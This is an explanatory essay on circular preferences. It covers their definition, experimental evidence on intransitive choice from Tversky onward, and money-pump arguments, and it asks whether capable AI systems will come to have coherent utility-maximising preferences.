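# Circular preferences in intelligent agents: whether machines should be expected to have them, and whether reflection removes them

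## What is a circular preference?

An agent has circular preferences when it prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and so on, until it prefers the last to the first. This pattern is called a preference cycle, or just a cycle. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to stamp B, stamp B to stamp C, and stamp C to stamp A. Each preference is ordinary by itself, but together they leave her without a favourite, because whichever stamp she chooses, she prefers another. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which also describes a strong tradition, especially in economics, of treating cycles as irrational.

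Circular preferences matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence because many forecasts assume that machines won't have them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reconstructed the reasoning in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). According to this reasoning, whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give outcomes consistent numerical values and maximise the expected total, so a very capable machine should end up pursuing goals in a consistent way. A machine with circular preferences has no such values to maximise.

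### Preference, indifference and utility

A preference is a comparison of two things from an agent's point of view. It differs from a liking, which concerns only one thing, and from the claim that X is better than Y no matter who is judging. If the collector strictly prefers A to B, she does not also prefer B to A. If she is indifferent between them, she ranks them as equally good.

An agent's preferences satisfy completeness if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They satisfy transitivity if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The stamp collector's preferences violate transitivity because she prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A.

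Transitivity can also fail in a milder way. Consider a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before it. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker may be indifferent between each pair of neighbouring cups and still prefer the first cup to the last, which has 999 grains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any loop with at least one strict preference "cyclic", which would include the coffee drinker's. The debate about machines concerns cycles in a narrower sense, where every preference is strict, as in the collector's case.

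A utility function gives each option one number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers counts here, so 3, 2, 1 does as well as 300, 20, 1. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. For the stamp collector, the proof that no utility function *u* can work takes two lines:

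*u*(A) > *u*(B), *u*(B) > *u*(C) and *u*(C) > *u*(A),

therefore *u*(A) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

### Four things that look like a cycle

Suppose an observer sees only which option an agent takes from each pair it is offered. The agent takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. A circular preference would explain these choices, but there are several other possible explanations.

An agent may choose in a circle because its preferences have gaps. For example, someone with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo may be unable to say which is better. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 euros a year in Lisbon would make her prefer Lisbon, but she still can't rank the improved Lisbon offer against Oslo. If she has to choose between two offers at a time, on separate occasions, she might take Lisbon over Oslo, Oslo over the improved Lisbon offer, and the improved Lisbon offer over the original. Those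 choices form a circle, but her only preference among the three offers is for more money in the same city.

The gaps in her preferences can be filled to give a consistent ranking, with Oslo at the top, at the bottom or in the middle. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that incomplete preferences can be completed in some way that respects transitivity. The stamp collector's three preferences fail this requirement, because adding more preferences would never turn them into a ranking.

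Some gaps in an agent's preferences close when it thinks harder or learns more, because it already had a preference to discover. Others could close in several ways, and some may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible example of the last kind, the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps need not harm the agent. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), the economist Michael Mandler argues that an agent with incomplete judgments or intransitive choices can protect itself by keeping what it has as a default.

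A change of mind can produce the same choices as a circular preference. The collector might prefer A to B on Monday and B to C on Tuesday, then like A less by Wednesday and choose C over it. She never held all three preferences at once, as a cycle requires. Such shifts can have ordinary causes (feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar, for instance). The natural check is to offer her A against B again. If she now takes B, her taste has changed.

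It can be hard to tell from a person's behaviour whether their preferences are incomplete or have changed. For example, people tend to keep what they already own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, notes that behavioural economists usually explain this by letting preferences change with possessions, as if the same person with different belongings were a different agent. He objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He proposes instead that preferences stay fixed but are incomplete.

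A collector can also choose in a circle by mistake. Suppose she ranks A above B above C but takes the wrong stamp one time in ten, independently for each pair. She chooses in a circle if she errs only on A versus C, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. She chooses in the opposite circle if she errs on both other pairs but gets A versus C right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Altogether, about nine runs in a hundred will show a loop even though her preferences are not circular. In general, for an error rate *e* the chance is *e*(1 − *e*), and someone who tosses a coin for every pair goes in a circle a quarter of the time. A single pass through the three comparisons is therefore weak evidence about whether her preferences are circular. If the observer repeats each comparison many times, errors of this kind average out and a real cycle remains.

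Lastly, the observer may have miscounted the options. The philosopher John Broome discusses a man, Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home counts as one option. But Maurice may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and respectable when the alternative is Rome. If so, there are two ways of staying at home, and he can rank all the options without a cycle, from best to worst: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

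Grace makes the same allowance for an agent that would trade fifteen blue balls for a red ball on a Tuesday but only ten on any other day. If the agent cares whether it is Tuesday, these preferences are consistent, though they look erratic to anyone who ignores the day.

Broome thinks we can always ask this question. Either the surrounding choice changes what the option is for the agent, and an accurate description should mention it, or it makes no difference and transitivity should hold. But a defender of transitivity can make any pattern of choice fit by adding details to the options until the cycle disappears. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out, no agent could then fail to meet the theory's standard. One response is to restrict which details count, either to those that it is reasonable to care about or to those that give the simplest good account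 of the agent's attitudes as a whole. Another is to accept the result and use the theory only to organise what an agent wants. The second response gives up on asking whether an agent has circular preferences, so answering that question requires some version of the first.

### Choices and inner states

So far "preference" has meant both what an agent does and whatever inside the agent makes it do so. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed keeping only the first meaning. In the simplest version of this approach, which economists call revealed preference, an agent ranks X at least as high as Y if it ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. This makes preferences complete, because an agent offered two options must end up with one of them. The woman with the two job offers would count as having a preference between Lisbon and Oslo, even though she would sincerely deny it.

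Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. Some who hold that preferences are mental states class machines with plants and institutions, whose behaviour can be interpreted as choice although no mental state lies behind it. For functionalists, however, a preference is whatever plays the right part in weighing options and producing action, whether in a human, an animal or a machine, and it is real to the extent that we need it in the best theory of the behaviour. The functionalist view suits the question about machines better, because it lets us study a system's internal structure without first settling whether it has a mind.

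Identifying a circular preference in a machine requires looking at its internal workings as well as its choices. Grace was replying to an argument from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who observed, as others had before him, that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it actually makes, given the whole history of the world up to that moment, and 0 to everything else. If choices were the only evidence and options could be defined this finely, no machine could ever count as having a circular preference, however it worked internally.

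Grace answers that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the creature actually has, and illustrates the difference with two stationary cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple are enjoying each other's company and don't want to be anywhere else. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each refuses to go along with the other's plan. The cars look the same from the street, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second may drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

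The difference is physical, and it affects what happens later. It therefore matters for reflection, in which an agent examines its own preferences and can change them. Whether a machine will revise itself depends on whether its parts conflict, and its past choices may not reveal that. Choices are still indispensable evidence, because they are much easier to observe than motives.

The analogy is simpler than the real case, because everyone knows what a person in a car is, and it is far less clear what would count as a preference inside a machine. Grace acknowledges this difficulty. An incoherent agent's preferences can't be consistent numbers attached to everything, but they might be a list of pairwise comparisons, a table from situations to actions, or noisy feelings about options together with some fixed prohibitions. She leans towards "decision criteria" such as "given X and Y, choose X"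 and "given Y and Z, choose Y". These two rules imply nothing about what to do with Z and X, so an agent could also have a third rule, "given Z and X, choose Z". The three rules don't contradict each other as instructions, and they conflict only when read as a ranking of outcomes.

### One outcome, two descriptions

Ranking outcomes also assumes that a preference for an outcome doesn't depend on how the outcome is described. Formal logics of preference usually build this in by allowing a sentence to be replaced with any logically equivalent one.

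The way an option is described can make people's preferences look circular. A yoghurt that is 95 percent fat-free contains 5 percent fat. Suppose a shopper chooses the yoghurt over an apple when the label says "95 percent fat-free", but the apple over the yoghurt when it says "5 percent fat". If her preferences are about the food itself, she prefers each to the other, which strict preference rules out by definition. The label is a frame, a way of presenting an option that makes some of its aspects prominent. One view is that the frame distorted what she really wanted. Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites for the opposing view, hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, partly from the framing. If so, she may have had no settled preference for the label to distort.

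Framing is easy to confuse with Maurice's situation, because in both cases the preference changes when the setting does. But Maurice can point to a difference in the outcome, since he has to live with having turned down a mountain trip, whereas the shopper gets the same yoghurt either way. Many cases fall between these two, and how many cycles one finds in an agent depends on where one draws the line. If every difference in presentation makes a new outcome, nobody has cycles, but if none does, ordinary shame and tact start to look irrational.

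Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI systems that would work like the brain, thinks framing of this sort will not be unique to humans. In a comment on one of his essays, a reader who assumed that humans have circular preferences asked whether intelligent machines could have them too. Byrnes replied that he certainly expects them to, but he also expects them to have fewer as they learn and think more.

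## How can attending to different aspects of an outcome produce a cycle?

Byrnes expects machines to have circular preferences because of how he thinks a mind compares outcomes. The world is too complex to fit in any brain or chip, so an agent evaluates a thought about an outcome rather than the full outcome. In forming that thought, it attends to some aspects, such as the number of plates in a set or how beautiful they are, and ignores others. The same outcome can therefore seem better or worse depending on which aspects come to mind, and Byrnes thinks this can make the agent's preferences circular.

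### The prize plates

In his example, a prize winner can choose five lovely plates (A), five lovely plates and ten ugly ones (B), or five OK plates (C). Suppose a lovely plate has a beauty of 10, an OK plate 6 and an ugly plate 1.

| Set | Contents | Number of plates | Average beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of beauty 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5 of beauty 10, 10 of beauty 1 | 15 | 4 |
| C | 5 of beauty 6 | 5 | 6 |

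If the winner chooses between A and B, she notices that B has more plates and takes it, since she can keep the ugly ones as spares. Between B and C, she notices average quality and takes C, which averages 6 to B's 4. Between C and A, she again notices average quality and takes A, which averages 10 to C's 6. So she prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B.

Byrnes says only that some people plausibly have this circular preference. As far as he knows, nobody has done the experiment.

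The winner cares about two aspects, but that isn't enough to produce the cycle. Suppose she gives the number of plates a weight *w* and average beauty a weight 1 − *w*, and uses the same weights in every comparison. The sets are then worth:

*V*(A) = 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

*V*(B) = 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*)

*V*(C) = 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*)

She prefers B to A only if *w* is above 3/8, and C to B only if *w* is below 1/6, so no weight meets both conditions. Her ranking is B, A, C if *w* is above 3/8; A, B, C if it is between 1/6 and 3/8; and A, C, B if it is below 1/6.

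The cycle returns if the weights depend on the comparison. Let *w* be 0.8 when she compares A with B, because the extra plates stand out, and 0.1 in the other two comparisons. She then prefers B to A (12.8 against 6), C to B (5.9 against 5.1), and A to C (9.5 against 5.9). The weight on number has to fall by more than half between the first comparison and the second, so a slight shift of attention would not be enough.

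An agent with a utility function can't have a cycle, so in a cycle at least one option's value must depend on what the agent compares it with. This holds for any way of combining aspects, not just for weighted sums.

### Would anyone choose C over B?

One reader told Byrnes that the example made no sense, because B contains five lovely plates and C contains only five OK ones. The winner could take B, use the lovely plates and throw the rest away. If she values each set by the best use she could make of it, B is worth at least as much as A, and A is worth more than C, so there is no cycle.

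Byrnes answered that many people wouldn't think of splitting the set. He suggested imagining fifteen plates of the same design, all mixed up, ten of them cracked or chipped. Many people would look at the set as a whole and conclude that they couldn't eat off it.

Byrnes thinks that some of the same people wouldn't choose A over B. If the five good plates in A are identical to five of the plates in B, seeing A may give them the idea of using those five and doing something else with the rest of B. Seeing C is less likely to give them this idea. The cycle would therefore occur only in people who think of splitting B when they see it beside A but not when they see it beside C.

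This makes the example more believable, but it also makes choosing C over B look like an oversight. It is less clear that the winner has two reasonable ways of looking at the plates.

### Dinnerware and trading cards

The closest experiment to the plates example is by Hsee (1998), who compared a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces with a larger set that had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw the sets separately judged the smaller one more favourably, but people who saw them side by side favoured the larger one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Less is better effect*, the larger set had 40 pieces, nine of them broken, and the amounts people would pay reversed in the same way.

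*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls these two ways of judging separate evaluation and joint evaluation. Hsee's explanation is that people who see one option alone rely on aspects that are easy to evaluate, even if other aspects matter more. Anyone can see that a broken plate is bad, but it is harder to say whether 31 pieces is a lot. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* adds that people judge a single option against what they think is average for that kind of product, but judge two options against each other.

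The effect seems to be robust. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) reports a "mostly successful" close replication. The economist John List had also found it in 2002 among sports card traders. When they saw only one bundle, they valued a set of good cards more than the same set with some poorer cards added, but when they saw both bundles, they valued the larger one more.

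In these studies, people ranked the same two options in one order when they saw them separately and in the opposite order when they saw them together. This is a reversal rather than a cycle. In a cycle, someone who sees at least three options two at a time chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

The results support some steps of Byrnes's example more than others. When people saw both dinnerware sets, they favoured the one with more pieces, just as the prize winner takes B over A. When people judged the sets separately, bad pieces lowered the value they placed on the whole set, as must happen for her to take C over B. However, she sees B and C together, and Hsee's participants didn't mark down the larger set when they could compare it with the smaller one, perhaps because the two sets shared 24 pieces, which made the larger one obviously better. B and C share no plates, so the experiment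 doesn't settle how people would choose between them.

### Ignoring small differences

A single rule can also produce a cycle. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who thinks intelligence is much more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. The scores below are made up to illustrate this rule.

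| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are only 3 points apart, so the employer takes X, who has more experience. For the same reason the employer takes Y over Z. But Z scores 6 points more than X, so the employer takes Z over X.

Decision theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Unlike the coffee drinker with the 1,000 cups, the employer uses experience to break each tie, which turns every indifference into a strict preference.

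Under this rule, the employer's attention switches from one aspect to the other as the gap in IQ grows. But Tversky showed that cycles can arise even when an agent considers every aspect in every comparison. Suppose a second employer compares the applicants one aspect at a time and adds up the advantages on each side. Each extra year of experience adds 6 to an applicant's score, and an IQ advantage adds the square of the difference. Between neighbours, two extra years of experience add 12, which outweighs the 9 added by 3 extra IQ points. Between X and Z, four extra years add 24, but 6 extra IQ points add 36, so this employer's preferences form the same cycle as the first employer's.

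Tversky proved that if agents add up advantages in this way and the options differ on three or more aspects, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. With two aspects, advantages need not count in proportion to their size, but the same rule must apply to both aspects, apart from a change of units. The second employer breaks this condition by squaring differences in IQ but not in experience.

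Comparing options aspect by aspect is often easier, because judging the gap between two IQ scores is simpler than putting a total value on a person. Tversky expected the way information is presented to influence which method people use. If each candidate in an election sets out all their views at once, voters are more likely to form an overall judgment of each candidate. If the campaign goes issue by issue, voters are more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and add up the differences.

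### Majority voting among aspects

A third way to produce a cycle is to choose whichever option is better on most aspects. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares equally about rent, location and quiet.

| Aspect | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | X | Y | Z |
| Location | Y | Z | X |
| Quiet | Z | X | Y |

Flat X is better than flat Y on rent and quiet, Y is better than flat Z on rent and location, and Z is better than X on location and quiet. Each flat beats one of the others by two aspects to one, so a flat hunter who counts aspects prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

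The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for voters, whose majority preferences can form a cycle even if each voter ranks the options consistently. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May applied the idea to a single person, with aspects in place of voters.

The flat hunter gives every aspect the same weight in every comparison. Her preferences form a cycle because she counts the aspects on which each flat wins and ignores the size of each win, so X's middling level of quiet helps it against Y but not against Z. If she instead gave each flat 3 points for ranking first on an aspect, 2 for second and 1 for third, each flat would have 6 points and she would be indifferent between them.

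A similar cycle can occur with three lotteries that each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9 euros, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 euros on average. But if the draws are independent, the first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, the second has the same chance of paying more than the third, and so does the third of paying more than the first. Someone who always chooses whichever of any two lotteries is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

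Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this fact, which mathematicians call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. They report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference over such lotteries, even after allowing for explanations in which preferences vary but are always transitive. But *Risky decision making* (2016) cites an experiment in which cycles did not appear, although a family of models that includes majority voting implied that they had to.

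### Real cycles or noise?

Tversky tested his rule on choices between pairs of gambles drawn from a series of five. The first gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He printed the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in chance were hard to judge. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

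He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. One participant took the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15 percent of the time.

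To allow for inconsistent answers, Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Preferences in this sense should still be transitive, a condition known as weak stochastic transitivity. He found statistically significant violations in five of the eight participants.

These cycles depended on how much the gambles differed in their chances of winning and their prizes. Tversky gave a short version of the test to 36 other students, and 13 showed the circular pattern with the original gambles. Only six did so when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and eight did when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

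In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15, and gave each one profiles spaced to match that student's threshold for ignoring a difference in ability. About 31 percent of their triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from inconsistent answers alone. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. After seeing his cycles, one student said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

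In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that results like these don't show that anyone had a circular preference. They imagine a student, Jim, who keeps offering his adviser two places to meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so on any given day she has a consistent ranking. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The three rankings form the same pattern as those of the flats, with days instead of aspects, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up her choices. Tests of language models face the same difficulty, since a model's answers also vary from one run to the next.

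Regenwetter and colleagues propose a test that allows for such shifts. Let *P*(xy) be the proportion of the time that someone chooses x over y. If the person has a consistent ranking at every moment, then whenever x is above y and y is above z, x is also above z. It follows that

*P*(xy) + *P*(yz) − *P*(xz) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Someone who chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time, and x over z 70 percent of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more orderly than the adviser's.

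By this standard, only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly violated transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of his gambles and two new sets. Two of the resulting 54 data sets, both from the same student, showed significant violations, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The results fit those of Birnbaum (2010), who found that few people's choices between gambles are compatible with any version of Tversky's rule.

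However, someone with a circular preference can still pass this test. Suppose a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but makes the wrong choice a third of the time. They will choose x over y, y over z and z over x in two thirds of cases each, just like Jim's adviser. In general, if the error rate is *e*, the left side of the inequality is 2 − 3*e*, which exceeds 1, and so reveals the cycle, only if *e* is below one third.

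More recent analyses have found more cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's gambles experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in total. For 35 percent of them, the data strongly supported a model in which preferences violate weak stochastic transitivity. For 23 percent, the data supported a model that also fails the stricter test of Regenwetter and colleagues. These percentages may be somewhat low because the total includes 26 people whom the original experimenters had screened out and for whom no data were available.

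Ranyard and colleagues also used each person's choices in one set of data to predict who would choose in a circle in another. Cycles appeared in 20 of the 29 people for whom they had predicted them, and in five of the 31 for whom they had not. Random errors would not recur in the same people like this. Most people with cycles seemed to weigh differences on both aspects, like the second employer, and few seemed to ignore small differences altogether.

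*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from errors. People usually take longer to choose, and make more errors, when they find the options nearly equal. So if a cycle is due to errors, at least one of its choices should tend to be slow. In two existing datasets, 54 percent and 90 percent of apparent violations of transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices.

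Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test, which counts a person as preferring x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. One participant chose lottery A over B 65 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and C over A 60 percent. All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. Another participant's choices looked just as circular, at 55, 80 and 60 percent, but one of the three preferences failed the test.

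This is some of the best evidence that people have circular preferences, but it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. It is also not fully independent of the work by Ranyard and colleagues, because the data behind the 90 percent figure come from one of the four replications they used.

The most common cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found were chains of small trade-offs. For example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they started with. Tversky's participants did the reverse, preferring the larger prize in the small steps and the better chance in the large one. Both groups traded money against probability at one rate when the differences were small and at another when they were large.

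## What does an agent lose by preferring in a circle?

The usual objection to circular preferences is that they cost money. An agent that keeps paying to trade what it has for something it prefers can end up with the option it started with and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

### A penny for the same slice

The best-known example in discussions of AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom when the seller offers her pineapple instead for one cent, and she pays. Before she gets the pineapple, he offers to change it to onion for free, and then to change the onion to mushroom, also for free. She agrees both times. She ends up with the mushroom slice she would have had anyway and one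 cent less.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. She could have kept the mushroom slice and the cent. The example relies on four premises:

- She acts on each pairwise preference. If the seller offers her a slice she prefers to the one she has, she takes it.
- She will pay a little for an improvement. If she prefers pineapple to mushroom, there is some sum, perhaps tiny, that she would give up for the change.
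- She doesn't look ahead. She judges each offer as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice.
- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and they concern only the slice and the money she ends up with.

The argument is much older than the pizza example. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe a Mr S., who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He goes by rank when the salaries are $500 apart and by salary when they are $1,000 apart, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The head of department charges him $25 to be an associate rather than an assistant professor, and another $25 to be a full professor. The head then offers to make him an assistant professor, since he prefers that to being a full professor. Davidson,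 McKinsey and Suppes credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation.

Their main complaint about Mr S. is that he has no rational choice, rather than that he loses money. They hold that a choice is rational only if the agent prefers no other option to the one picked, and Mr S., like the stamp collector, has no such option. Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Preferring one job to another may mean only that it is the one to take when those two are on offer, which leaves open which to take when all three are. For example, the flat hunter who counts aspects could reasonably say that any of her three flats would do. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. A money pump works on both kinds because it offers only two options at a time.

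### Seeing the trades coming

The obvious objection is that the customer would stop trading if she knew which offers were coming. As the philosopher Frederic Schick put it in 1986, she need not act as if she "wore blinders". The objection is serious because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. The pump shows that something is wrong with her preferences only if she still loses money when she knows the whole series of offers in advance.

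Suppose she does know, and decides by backward induction. She predicts what she would do at the last offer, uses that to decide about the one before, and so on back to the first. At the third offer she would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting onion at the second would leave her with mushroom, while refusing it would leave her with pineapple. She prefers pineapple, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping the mushroom and paying a cent for the pineapple. She buys the pineapple and then refuses the onion. Her preferences are still circular, but she has paid only for something she wanted.

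Rabinowicz once accepted this defence, but in 1997 he found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. In his version, a persistent seller makes three offers whatever happens and repeats any offer the customer refuses. Suppose the first two changes are free and the seller charges a cent for the last one, from onion back to mushroom.

The customer knows that she will accept the final offer, since it gives her something she prefers and nothing comes after it. Refusing an earlier offer therefore won't end the trading, and only means that she will make one fewer trade. At the second offer, she can make both remaining trades or only the last, and she accepts because she always prefers the result of going one step further round the cycle. At the first offer, she expects to make three trades if she accepts and two if she refuses. Three trades leave her with mushroom less a cent, and two leave her with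 onion. She prefers mushroom, even at the cost of a cent, so she accepts all three offers, knowing how the trading will end.

Critics of backward induction object that the customer's reasoning depends on what she would do after refusing an offer, even though the same reasoning implies that a rational person would never refuse one. If she did refuse, she would have evidence that she doesn't always act rationally, and she might stop trusting her predictions about her later choices. Without those predictions, the argument for accepting the first offer fails.

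Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this by reversing the order of the offers. The customer again starts with mushroom, but now accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing it leads to the next one. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up, because she reasons in that order.

| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
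|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a cent to keep the mushroom | Mushroom, less a cent | Onion, from offer 2 | Accept |
| 2. Change mushroom to onion | Onion | Pineapple, from offer 3 | Accept |
| 3. Change mushroom to pineapple | Pineapple | Mushroom | Accept |

The agent pays a cent at the first offer for a slice she already owns, and the seller never has to make the other two offers.

This version doesn't require her to trust herself after a mistake. If refusing offer 1 were rational, she would reach offer 2 with her confidence in herself intact. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, she would reach offer 3 still confident and take the pineapple. But she prefers onion to pineapple, so refusing offer 2 can't have been rational, and she would take the onion. She prefers mushroom less a cent to onion, so refusing offer 1 can't have been rational either.

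The same design works for a cycle of any length, and the price can be much higher than a cent. Suppose that she has just over a million dollars and would always pay one more cent to move to the option she prefers, however much she had already spent. The seller can then draw up a list of about 100 million offers, each costing one cent more than the next, and she will pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer to keep her slice.

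Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets out the assumptions the upfront pump needs to prove that circular preferences are irrational. It assumes that a strict preference is worth paying something for, that the agent reasons backwards at the points it can reach without a mistake, that such a series of offers is possible, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Two further assumptions are more open to dispute.

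One assumption is that only the options still open to the agent should affect its choice. The customer therefore can't count an earlier plan as a reason to turn down the onion at offer 2, and she can't count her earlier refusals either. A later section discusses sticking to a plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post that doesn't defend cycles, asks why anyone should accept a norm of rationality based on such unrealistic assumptions.

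The other is that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson holds this because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. So he considers it irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet a money pump, and he says his argument does not aim to show that avoiding cycles is useful. But usefulness matters a great deal for predicting what machines will be like. A machine that never meets a money pump loses nothing to one, so a forecast that machines will stop having circular preferences needs some evidence about the losses they are likely to face.

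### Losses without a seller

An agent with circular preferences can lose even when no one sets out to exploit it. Yudkowsky borrows the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides, though the drivers have no plan to exploit anyone.

Suppose a visitor to a park prefers the lake to the rose garden, the rose garden to the bandstand, and the bandstand to the lake. If she always walks to the place she prefers to the one she is in, she will keep walking until the park closes. Looking ahead may not stop her, because the lake is still there after she decides not to walk to it. Her situation is closer to that of a customer with a persistent seller than to that of one whose seller leaves at the first refusal. If she cares about where she ends the day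 and has a fixed number of moves left, Rabinowicz's reasoning applies to her too, and she will make every move.

An agent can also lose things other than time or money. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. If she made each trade because she preferred the result, and if she prefers more apples to fewer, her preferences form a cycle of four baskets of fruit. Others could make these trades with her without knowing about the cycle, because she valued an orange at four apples when she bought and at two or three when she sold.

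Foresight can even make an agent turn down free money. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes a case of self-defeating behaviour that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later compared with their own pump. In pizza terms, the customer starts with mushroom. She can swap it for onion, then the onion for pineapple, and then the pineapple for mushroom plus a free cent, but refusing any swap ends the series. At the last offer she would keep the pineapple, because she prefers it to mushroom plus a cent. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would keep the onion. That makes the first offer a choice between mushroom and onion, and she keeps the mushroom. If she had accepted all three swaps, she would have had the same slice and a cent.

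In this case nobody gains from her mistake, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count it as exploitation. Gustafsson is reluctant to rest the argument on missed gains, because there are endless series of offers in which even agents with consistent preferences end up with less than they could have had. He needs to identify something that goes wrong only for irrational agents. But in judging how well an agent with circular preferences will do, a missed gain counts as much as a payment.

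### A return ticket to Paris

All these examples assume that the agent cares only about where it ends up. Suppose a woman pays to fly to Paris for a week and then pays to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, but nobody would say the airline had pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The visitor to the park might say she likes walking, and the pizza customer that she enjoys changing her order. If so, they have paid for something they wanted, and their preferences may not be circular.

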